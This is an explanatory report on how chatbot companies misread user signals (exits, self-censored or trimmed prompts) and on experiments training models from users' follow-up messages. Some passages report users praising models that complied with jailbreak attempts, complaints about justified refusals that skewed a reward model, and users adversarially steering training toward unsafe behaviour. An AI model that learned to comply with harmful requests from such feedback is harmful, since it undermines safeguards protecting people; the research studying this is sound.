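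People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than correct ones. Refusals without an explanation had a satisfaction score of about 1.2. When the assistant refused only twice, giving a reason such as conflicting information raised the score to 1.9. When it refused four times, giving a reason raised the score only to 1.4, an increase that could have been due to chance.

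The experiment measured ratings and required participants to get through all 18 questions, so it doesn't show who would have left. Participants also hadn't chosen the questions and had little reason to care about the answers. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine might well prefer a refusal to a guess.

If real users do feel the same way, though, both simple rules for labelling exits cause problems. If dissatisfied people are the ones who leave, labelling exits as failures will penalise honest refusals more heavily than false answers. If satisfied people are the ones who leave, labelling exits as successes rewards convincing false answers. Before calculating anything, a developer has to decide whether the 800 "good" answers in the earlier example are the ones that pleased people or the ones that were true.

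### What happens after the last message

When the man with the train ticket closes the chat window, the app may record when he left but not why. A language model could judge that the answer was correct, but he might have found it too long to follow.

A user who abandons a conversation might also have got the answer elsewhere. A search engine at least records which link someone chose before leaving, but a chatbot company usually can't see that a user has asked a colleague or pasted the same question into a rival's product. The company can therefore mistake its assistant's failure for a success.

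A company can more easily observe whether a user comes back, provided he signs in to the same account. If he uses a second account, the company will see one lost customer and one new one. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of developers' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant at all in the following four. Developers whose messages were more negative were less likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation. People return to a tool for many reasons, including that their employer provides it.

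A user may also return for an unrelated reason. If the man comes back a week later for a recipe, his return is almost no evidence of whether the refund answer helped. If he asks about the refund again, the first answer may have failed, or it may have worked well enough to get him to the next step, where the railway asks for a photograph of the ticket.

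## Prompts that users trim, disguise or never send

The man with the train ticket sent his question, so the company has a record of it, but the woman who typed a question about a symptom and then deleted it left almost no record. She could also have kept the question to herself, asked it in vaguer terms, pretended to ask for someone else, or opened a chat that the company promises not to remember. These are all forms of self-censorship, but each leaves a different record and can mislead the company in a different way.

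| What the user does | What the company's records show | What a developer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Never types the question | Nothing | Few people want to know this |
| Types it and deletes it | Nothing, or at most that someone began a message | The user lost interest |
| Leaves out personal details | A short, ordinary prompt | The user wanted a general answer |
| Asks "for a friend" | A detailed prompt about somebody else | The user has such a friend |
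| Uses a temporary chat, a second account or another tool | A gap in the main account | The user doesn't care about the subject |

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) draws on accounts from 18 Americans, 14 women and four non-binary people, who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. One wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but didn't, because she "didn't want to share that". Another kept her questions general and accepted general answers. A third asked about period cramps from a separate account, using a private browser and a connection that hid their location, so that the company would see only a "random user".

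Some questions about a friend really are about a friend. One participant, who lived in a state that bans abortion, had looked for nearby clinics to help a friend who feared she was pregnant. An assistant would have been wrong to assume that the participant was the one who might be pregnant.

### Posts that people wrote and didn't publish

*Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) measured how often 3.9 million users in the United States and Britain typed something and then held it back during 17 days in July 2012. The study counted a post or comment as self-censored if someone typed at least five characters and didn't publish within ten minutes. Facebook's servers received only a yes or no for each attempt, not the text.

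In those 17 days, 71% of users held back at least one post or comment. They didn't publish 33% of the posts and 13% of the comments they began. Das and Kramer had expected lower rates and think that false positives inflated them. Someone who typed "Happy" and then stopped to answer the door counted as self-censoring, as did someone who spent eleven minutes on a long post and then published it. The measure also missed posts that users thought of but never started typing.

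Facebook users held back 38% of posts to groups and 34% of status updates, but only 25% of posts on a friend's page. Das and Kramer suggest that people hold back status updates because the audience is unclear, and group posts because a group's subject is so narrow that they doubt their post belongs there. People who used more of Facebook's tools for choosing an audience held back more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

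These people mostly worried about what their friends would think. A chatbot user has no friends reading along but may hesitate for other reasons, such as concern about the company, the law or what the assistant will remember. The 33% is therefore not an estimate of how many prompts people delete, but it does show that abandoned drafts can make up a large share of what people begin to write, and that a company can count them if it chooses to.

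### Reading and searching after June 2013

Researchers can detect questions that people never type only as a shortfall in the total. They had a rare chance to look for such a shortfall in June 2013, when newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting phone records and, through a programme called PRISM, data from internet companies. The news changed people's beliefs about who was watching them, while the pages available to them stayed much the same.

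Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's public index of search volume to track 282 search terms in eleven countries, according to The Living Library's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was. In the United States, searches for terms that raters thought could get them into trouble with the government fell by about 5%, according to Tucker in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. The index measures only relative popularity, so it can't be used to count the lost searches.

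In a 2016 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Penney used actual counts of page views. He took 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) describes the method, an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before the news and another to the months after:

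views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the news + error

Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before the news. "After" is 0 until June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures the sudden jump or drop. β₃ measures any change in the monthly growth.

| Articles | Immediate change | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | Down more than 30% | No significant change |
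| The 47 without "Hamas" | Down just under 25% | From 41,421 more views each month to 26,092 fewer |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down 15% | Still rising |

Penney left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership in November 2012 and July 2014. That is reasonable, but his evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving it out. The second war fell in the second-to-last month of the data, where a single high value can change the slope of the whole trend line. Penney acknowledges that a study of Bing searches and of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, found that people's behaviour changed after the news but soon returned to normal.

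A before-and-after comparison can show that reading fell at a particular time, and by more than the earlier trend would predict, but it is much weaker evidence of why. Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% at the same point, so Penney attributes only the remaining ten percentage points or so of the fall in views of the sensitive articles to something specific to them. This assumes that those articles would otherwise have followed the rest of Wikipedia. He couldn't check that assumption against people who hadn't heard the news, because the news could have reached anyone.

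Page views also don't identify readers. The same fall could come from a few people who stopped reading, from many who read slightly less, or from people who went elsewhere. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), which is below the midpoint of 3, though Penney takes it as a sign that people would stay away.

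Fear of surveillance is still the most plausible explanation for part of the fall, since Google searches for sensitive terms dropped after the same news. The article on dirty bombs hadn't become worse in June 2013, and people had no obvious reason to become less curious about the subject. An editor who used page views to decide which articles deserved attention would have neglected this one anyway.

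### What people keep from chatbots

Of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed, 15 had withheld something from a chatbot, such as their name, their age or details of their health. Most were comfortable asking about sexual and reproductive health in general, but 12 thought abortion was different. Six of the nine who lived in states that ban abortion said they would avoid asking chatbots about it because of the legal risk. Four of the nine in states where it is legal said they would avoid it too, some because they wanted a more reliable source.

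Only three people had actively used a chatbot's privacy and security settings, for example by turning off memory or opening temporary chats. Fifteen believed that a company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. Someone who doesn't trust deletion has more reason to leave a detail out in the first place.

Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common these behaviors are. Everyone in the study had already asked a chatbot about these subjects, so it missed people too worried to ask.

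People don't always think about privacy while working on a task. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) asked ten computer-science students to use a copy of ChatGPT's interface to summarise emails, search contracts and draft messages. The researchers had planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the documents. In the first session, eight students showed no sign of considering whether to protect this information, and none of the ten looked for the privacy settings.

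The same ten students knew that they could have left things out. When surveyed at least a week before the first session, all ten named this as a way to protect sensitive information (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*).

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal data. It let the student replace each item with a label, a false value or a less exact version, such as a birth year instead of a full date of birth. Nine students tried to send such data, and eight of them replaced at least some of it. Seven of the ten students later said the study had made them more cautious.

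The panel always came second, so practice may explain part of the change, and the students were handling invented data instead of their own secrets. Even so, the first session is a reason not to read too much into disclosure. A student who pasted in an entire contract was looking for a clause about repairs and hadn't decided that she was happy to share the whole document.

Students decided what to remove based on the task as well as on how private the information was. Several kept names because the chatbot needed them to tell people apart. One didn't want to use false names because he would have had to correct them in the answer. Most left the memory setting on, expecting better answers or less typing. One student turned off both memory and training, then stopped removing details because he trusted the company's promise. Another opted out of training but doubted that it would make much difference.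 A privacy control can therefore lead users to include details they would otherwise remove, but only if they believe it works.

### When a warning goes too far

Reddit users face a similar choice when they ask strangers for advice under a false name. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 44 of them to finish comic strips about someone who wants to post about a sensitive subject. In one, Emma needs advice about a former partner who is harassing her. A tool estimates how many people her post could describe, and each added detail lowers the estimate. For example, about 170 million women live in the United States, but only about 11 million of them play tennis.

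The participants wrote 132 short stories about what happened next. In 87, the character edited the post to make it safer. In 25, the character didn't post, deleted what they had posted or left Reddit altogether. In one story, the character removed so much that the replies were generic and unhelpful.

These stories show how the same warning could lead one person to remove a place name and another to give up on getting help. Because the people are imaginary, the stories don't show how often a real warning would stop someone from asking for help. A chatbot company that displayed such warnings might find fewer personal details in its logs and conclude that its users had become more careful, without seeing the people who had stopped asking.

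### Why people also tell chatbots so much

There is plenty of evidence that people confide in chatbots. Eleven of the 18 people in the reproductive health study disclosed personal information. One uploaded hormone test results, and another described her symptoms during an abortion at home and asked how much bleeding should worry her. One of the computer-science students said she had told ChatGPT about fears "that'd be hard for me to even share with a close friend".

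People can confide in an AI assistant and still censor themselves, because they decide case by case what to reveal. Someone may describe a symptom in detail but leave out her name, or discuss the menopause freely and never mention an abortion. People may also tell one audience what they hide from another. A student may confide in ChatGPT because no friend will hear about it, but turn to a friend with something she doesn't want a company to store.

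Chatbots' design also encourages disclosure. Participants told Kaleva and colleagues that chatbots felt intimate and asked follow-up questions, which other sources of information didn't. Giving chatbots more detail also brought more useful answers. Ten people were nonetheless concerned about how much intimate information the companies were collecting, so someone can disclose a lot and still be uneasy about it.

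Chat logs make users look more open than they are. Suppose 1,000 people want to ask about a sensitive condition. Three hundred don't ask, 200 ask in general terms and 500 give personal details. Personal details then appear in 71% of the 700 logged prompts, although only 50% of the people who wanted to ask gave any.

### How hiding misleads the developer

A company can mistake users' reluctance to raise a subject for a lack of interest in it. If 1,000 people wonder about hay fever and another 1,000 about miscarriage, but 800 ask a chatbot about hay fever and only 200 about miscarriage, the company sees four times as much demand for advice on hay fever. It then collects more examples and runs more tests on hay fever, so those answers improve faster. People who do ask about miscarriage get weaker answers and have less reason to ask again, which makes demand for that subject look even lower.

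Collecting more chats won't correct this. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. The 200 people who asked are probably not typical of the 1,000 who wondered. They may live where the law poses no threat to them, or trust the company more, and an assistant trained on their questions will suit people like them.

Temporary chats can produce the same gap even though the user gets an answer. Keeping a question about miscarriage out of training and memory protects the person who asks it. But if most people ask such questions in temporary chats, the shared model learns little from them, and each person's own assistant won't remember the conversation next time.

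A trimmed prompt causes a different problem, because it does enter the log and looks complete:

1. A woman asks whether a common medicine is safe and leaves out that she is pregnant.
2. The assistant answers the question it received, with general advice for adults.
3. She finds the answer useless and presses thumbs-down.
4. The company stores the prompt, the answer and the bad rating. Nothing in the record points to a missing detail.
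5. Training makes similar answers to similar prompts less likely, although this one was correct for what she had asked.

The model might learn to ask first for personal details that a user wanted to withhold. It might also learn to guess them, which would make its answers worse for people who had left nothing out. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) warn in *Ask ChatGPT* that strict privacy controls can make a chatbot's answers less personal or less useful, so a user who turns off memory could teach the model the same habits without trimming any prompts.

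Some users know that leaving out details will get them a less useful answer. The woman who asked general questions expected general answers, and she might well have rated them fairly. The harm to training is greatest when users don't notice that their omission made the answer worse, or notice but still blame the assistant.

Disguising a prompt does more harm when the assistant has memory. If a 45-year-old user says she is 30, she may get advice that suits a younger woman, and the assistant may apply the wrong age to later, unrelated questions. If she says she is asking for a friend, it may record a friend who doesn't exist. If she asks her health questions from a second account, the assistant treats her as two people and doesn't connect her health worries with anything else it knows about her.

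Prompts can also give a false picture of a user who disguises nothing. One participant in the reproductive health study worried that if she looked up abortion out of curiosity and later had a miscarriage, someone might use her history to claim that she had ended the pregnancy. Another shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. Someone who fears such mistakes has reason to hide even innocent questions.

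### Should an assistant guess what someone is hiding?

An assistant that infers what a user left out may undo her attempt to keep it private. Suppose she doesn't mention her pregnancy because she doesn't want the company to know, but the assistant works it out from a question about medicine and an earlier one about nausea, then adjusts its advice. If the assistant stores that inference, the company has the information she withheld, and she may not know it. Wang and Kantarcioglu note that companies can retain what people share with chatbots and may use it for targeted advertising, so the company could also use the guess long after the conversation ends.

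Guessing at what users leave out of their prompts would change their behavior, just as tracking their pauses on a feed would. Users who know that an assistant makes these guesses might add false details or avoid the subject, which would leave the developer with worse data than before.

Even counting the posts people start but never send can feel intrusive. When Das and Kramer published their results, the Star Tribune complained that the things people choose not to share on Facebook "aren't entirely private". The researchers took care not to collect the text, but Facebook still learned that someone had started to write, and where on the site. That might be enough to embarrass someone who started a post in a group for people with a particular illness.

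Ignoring silence also harms people, because an assistant that treats every unasked question as a lack of interest will become worse at the subjects people are afraid to raise. This mainly hurts cautious users, who may have the most to lose from bad advice. Das and Kramer give the related example of a student who doesn't announce an event for fear of bothering his friends, some of whom would have liked to come. Das and Kramer would like Facebook to reduce that kind of silence, but they warn against trying to reduce self-censorship in general, because people are often wise not to post.

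The two sides are partly talking about different things. A company can learn from aggregate data or a survey that people avoid asking about miscarriage, without guessing what any one woman is hiding. It can then test its assistant's answers about miscarriage more thoroughly than the number of prompts alone would justify. It would still have to collect some data about a sensitive subject, and people may reasonably object to that too.

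Totals don't help with the trimmed question about medicine, since the assistant still doesn't know whether this user is pregnant. It can instead give everyone the general answer and add that the advice differs during pregnancy. The woman gets what she needs without revealing anything, and other users read one more sentence. This works when there are only a few likely omissions, because an answer that covered every possible illness, age and medicine would be too long to use.

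Participants in the reproductive health study suggested that an assistant that stores its guesses should let users manage them. This would help users see what the assistant had inferred, but correcting or deleting an entry could be awkward. A user wrongly listed as pregnant can fix the entry by telling the company that she isn't. If she is pregnant and deletes the entry, the company may wonder why.

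## Experiments that train on users' follow-up messages

An assistant can learn from what a user writes after reading its answer, even though it can't learn from details the user left out of the prompt. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways of training on these follow-up messages. All of them depend on the user replying, so each has to account for users who don't.

### Five kinds of feedback in ordinary chats

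These experiments began with *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). One of its authors read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. Of the 223 that remained after offensive and non-English conversations were excluded, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total.

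| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without a fix | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Every category except praise counts as negative. The researchers adapted an earlier scheme that had another category, for users who ignore an error and carry on. They dropped it because nobody can recognise such a case without first marking the error. That is reasonable, but the omission removes the only kind of avoidance in the scheme. They also excluded conversations with a single answer, leaving about 334,000 of the original million.

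A language model then searched these conversations and extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback. In a test on the conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, 43% of what it extracted was actually feedback, and it found 58% of the feedback present. It found about 15 negative cases for every positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't find this surprising, since correcting a model may get the user a better answer and thanking it won't, so a satisfied user has less reason to write.

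The researchers trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the users' feedback accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The original models had only learned to continue text, so almost any chat data would have helped. GPT-4 preferred the largest model's answers to the original's 75% of the time after training on random chats, 78% after training on praised answers, and 79% after further training that also pushed the model away from criticised answers.

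### How much feedback there is depends on who counts

Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand. Some of the conversations came from LMSYS, where people mainly test and compare chatbots, and others came from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also used WildChat, but classified the messages with language models. Their estimates differ widely.

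| Study | What counted as feedback | Share of WildChat follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Any of the five kinds above | 92% |
| Jin and colleagues | Refining or repeating a request, or praise | 45% |
| Peng and colleagues | Clear criticism or praise | 18% |

The 92% comes from only 34 conversations, and nearly half of the follow-ups in them came at the fifth turn or later, when almost every message contained feedback. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what counts as feedback. "Now make it longer" is a complaint about the answer if the user had expected a longer one, and a new request otherwise.

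Researchers also disagree about whether some messages count as positive or negative feedback. The 2024 scheme classes a request for clarification as negative, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement". If the man with the train ticket asked whether the refund rules also covered season tickets, one team might label the answer a failure and the other a success.

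Peng and colleagues also label some messages that contain no feedback as positive, if they closely resemble a message within two turns that does contain positive feedback. This added about 12,000 positive labels. The team checked 20 cases, and 90% supported the rule. The rule is a way of counting a lack of feedback as satisfaction, though with some evidence from the same conversation.

Automatic detection of feedback also adds errors. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and improved instructions. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. It correctly judged whether a message contained any feedback 42% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

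### When users praise the wrong answers

Training a model towards praised answers assumes that users praise good ones. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. When they read examples, they saw users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it into breaking its safety rules, and praised it to encourage more of the same. Rewarding those answers would teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

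Users also complain about refusals that were right. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers that Liu and colleagues sampled, and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so they might seem too rare to matter. But Peng and colleagues show that even a few can change a reward model. They trained one on about 186,000 answers labelled by users' reactions, after correcting about 572 cases in which a user had objected to a justified refusal. They then trained another without those corrections:

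| Test of the reward model | With corrections | Without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is harmful | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers an answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

The corrections affected about 0.3% of the labels. People who accept a refusal probably rarely reply to say so, which means most feedback on refusals comes from people who object.

### Training on what users said

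Users who complain often say what was wrong, and reducing the complaint to a "good" or "bad" label discards that information. Liu and colleagues tested whether using the information helps. They took conversations in which a user had criticised an answer and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write two replacements, one from the original request alone and one that also drew on the criticised answer and the criticism. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers.

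The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Trained on | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
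| New answers to requests whose first answer drew criticism | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement over the first row comes from imitating a stronger model. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the criticism, which helped on the short questions and hurt on the detailed ones. With LMSYS data, the criticism helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench.

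Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows detailed requests less closely because those requests already state what the user wants. If a user asks for a summary and then says she wanted bullet points, training on a bulleted answer to her first message teaches the model that people who ask for summaries want bullets. Some do, but the next user may want a paragraph.

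### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues train a model on the content of users' follow-ups without using a stronger model or any labels. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it would do with extra information. It relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

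1. A user sends a request, *x*. The model writes an answer, *y*, and the user replies with a follow-up message, *o*.
2. The researchers give the same model the request again, this time with the follow-up, and tell it to use that future message as a guide.
3. Instead of writing a new answer, the model recalculates the probability of each token in the old one.
4. Each token gets a score, which is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one.
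5. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely when the model has only the request.

If *y*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it, and π is the probability the model assigns, the score is

*A*ᵢ = log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)].

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, using invented numbers, that the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.8 and cuts the probability of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.05. "YES" scores +0.13 and the comma scores −2.5. Training will discourage the explanation and have little effect on "YES", whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

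Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They also trained one of the four on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows the change in each test score, in percentage points.

| Model | General chat | Following instructions | Maths and coding | Creative writing | Knowledge |
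|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | +0.9 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random chats | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Most of the gains are small, but the losses are also small, which is encouraging for a method that uses raw conversations. The researchers think it works best when a model can reliably interpret the user's follow-up. The models also had to rescore answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 because the logs contained none of the models' own answers.

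The same method can adapt an assistant to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. In another test, the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted to the new ones. But these simulated users replied to every answer and, as instructed, judged only whether it suited their stated tastes. They couldn't leave the conversation or exaggerate a complaint to influence later answers.

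### The idealised user behind the hidden reward

Developers often describe alignment as maximising a hidden reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), which is how much the user values an answer. In an appendix, Kleine Buening and colleagues connect their scores to this reward through two assumptions:

*p*(*o* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *p*(*o* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*))

π(*y* | *x*, *o*) ∝ π(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*o* | *x*, *y*)

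The first assumption is that the user is more likely to send a message if it is a common reply to such a request, *p*(*o* | *x*), or if sending it after this answer brings her a high reward, *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*). Apart from the *p*(*o* | *x*) term, this is the earlier exponential choice formula with β = 1. The second assumption is that the model uses Bayes' rule to treat the message as evidence about which answer came before it.

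From these assumptions, the researchers derive the average score of a whole answer:

average score = *r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*)

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the average reward over the messages the user might send after this answer, and *Z* is the average of exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*)) over common replies to the request. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the model "highly stylized" and offer it only as an interpretation, but even so it has two problems.

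*Z* also depends on the answer. If an answer becomes more valuable to the user by 1, whatever she writes next, then *r*(*x*, *y*) and log *Z* both rise by 1 and the score stays the same. Two users who are equally likely to send any given reply produce the same score, even if one loves the answer and the other is indifferent to it. Under these assumptions, the score measures how much an answer changes what the user writes, which can be very different from how much she likes the answer.

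The other problem is that the method gets the water example right by violating the second assumption. "I said YES or NO only" is a far more likely reply to a long answer than to a plain "YES", so a statistician who read it would raise the probability of the long answer. The real model lowers it, because its instructions tell it to use the message as guidance. The method's test results don't depend on the derivation, but the derivation gives little reason to believe that the method maximises what users value.

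Strategic messages weaken the connection further. A woman might enjoy an occasional joke from her assistant but worry that every answer will soon contain one, so she writes "No jokes, please" after a joke she liked. The method will then lower the probability of that joke. If only her own assistant learns from the message, she may get roughly what she wanted, though with fewer jokes than she would like. If the message trains a shared model, it also makes jokes less likely for people who never objected to them.

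Her reward for sending the message has two parts, her enjoyment of the joke and the benefit of fewer jokes later. Her enjoyment doesn't depend on what she wrote next, so it cancels out of the score, as before, leaving only the benefit of influencing later answers. The formula can therefore account for a strategic user, but it recovers her plan for the assistant rather than her opinion of the answer.

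*UPSHIFT* (2026), which also infers preferences from follow-ups, makes the more cautious assumption that users, on average, intervene to make the next response more satisfying. It allows for exceptions, since the model may misunderstand, the user's goals may change, or a message may just move the task along. Averaging over many messages should reduce the effect of these exceptions. It won't correct for a user who consistently overstates her dislikes, because her exaggerations all bias the average in the same direction.

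Jin and colleagues expect people to give more written feedback once they know that models learn from it. People who know this could also change what they say. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and that users might repeatedly push a model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Answers that get no reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped roughly 6,000 of about 20,000 WildFeedback conversations and got about 50,000 follow-ups from the 14,000 they kept. Their method also misses the last answer in each conversation they kept, because nobody replied to it. Assuming each of the 20,000 conversations had one answer without a reply, about 20,000 of 70,000 answers, or 29%, contributed no training signal. The share is probably higher in ordinary logs, since WildFeedback favours conversations in which people commented on the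 answer.

A change of subject has little effect on training either. When the next message was unrelated, such as an arithmetic problem after a request for an email, the scores were close to zero. That seems right if the user was happy with the email, but the chat-log studies found that dissatisfied users also change the subject, and the scores miss their dissatisfaction. The scores were occasionally slightly positive, so if the user had given up, training would count that as mild approval.

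Jin and colleagues try to learn from requests without a follow-up by using the same user's past conversations. A language model summarises these conversations in a "persona", which might record that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. The assistant then writes 64 answers to the request, a reward model uses the persona to score them, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

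This method doesn't treat her silence as either approval or complaint, so it avoids the mislabelling described earlier. But it needs users who give feedback at other times, because someone who always reads the answer and leaves would provide little to summarise. The researchers trained only on users with enough history and meaningful feedback, and tested on 100 users who had at least ten conversations each.

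*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated users to produce private thoughts and a rating after each answer, since real users may not put their opinions into words. Rewards from these simulators trained an assistant as well as rewards from a separate judge model did, with less than half the computing. A simulator can produce a plausible reaction for the man who closed the chat about his refund, but someone would still have to ask people like him whether it was accurate.

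### How much users' words add

When a user does reply, Jin and colleagues have the model rewrite its answer in light of the follow-up, then train it to prefer the rewrite. To see how much the user's words contributed, they also trained a model on rewrites made without the previous answer or the follow-up. OpenAI's o3 model compared each trained model's answers with the original ChatGPT answers and judged which the user would prefer.

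| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the follow-up | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the follow-up | 52.0% |

Rewriting alone added about 14 points, and the earlier answer and the user's message together added another 6. In a separate test, ten people preferred the answers of the model trained on users' messages over those of the untrained model 72.6% of the time.

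These gains depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Training on users' messages improved the result by more than 20 points with this filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. The researchers say the raw data contained harmful feedback, contradictions and "signals misaligned with common expectations". Filtering out those misaligned signals may also remove reasonable but unusual preferences.

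### Better answers that model judges reject

The filter is only as good as the models that do the scoring. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such models often miss the improvements that feedback brings, and that this is why Liu and colleagues found feedback so unhelpful. They had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise answers with and without the user's feedback. A stronger model then checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

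On 1,000 examples from real chats, feedback raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But when the checking model compared the two revisions without being shown the feedback, it usually chose the one made without feedback. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue, the checking model chose it in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Revisions made without feedback tended to have more changes of style, and the researchers think the checking model favoured these over the correction.

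If these results are right, a developer who uses a model to decide which user corrections to keep may throw away the ones the model most needs. But the evidence from real chats is weaker than it looks from the percentages. A human annotator checked a sample of the judge model's verdicts on whether an issue had been fixed, and agreement between the two was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low when most verdicts are the same, so the verdicts weren't necessarily close to random, but some of the judge's apparent mistakes could be cases where the supposedly fixed answer was no better.

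The comparison also somewhat favours feedback, because a model checked whether each revision addressed the user's message, and only one of the two revisions had been written with that message available.

A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew what needed fixing. They had planted errors in good answers to hard technical questions, such as swapping "greater than" for "less than". Agreement between humans and the model was 0.81. Feedback that explained the fix raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that revision 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. Feedback helps correct errors, and model judges overlook some corrections, though less often than the real chats suggest.

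In the planted-error experiment, a language model wrote the feedback, and most of it was more useful than a typical complaint. When the feedback was only that the answer was wrong, the gain shrank to about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train either model. They expect the benefits to carry over to training, but Liu and colleagues' results on WildBench are a reason for caution. A model judge also scored the WildBench tests, so the bias could explain some of the loss, but that wouldn't be evidence that training on the criticism helped.

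### Whose request is it?

Before revising the real answers, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that applied only to the person who gave it. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan, which is useful for her next recipe but not for everyone else's. A language model judged that 48% of the feedback would improve the answer for other people asking the same question, which suggests that about half of the feedback in real chats shouldn't be used to train a shared model. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's decisions.

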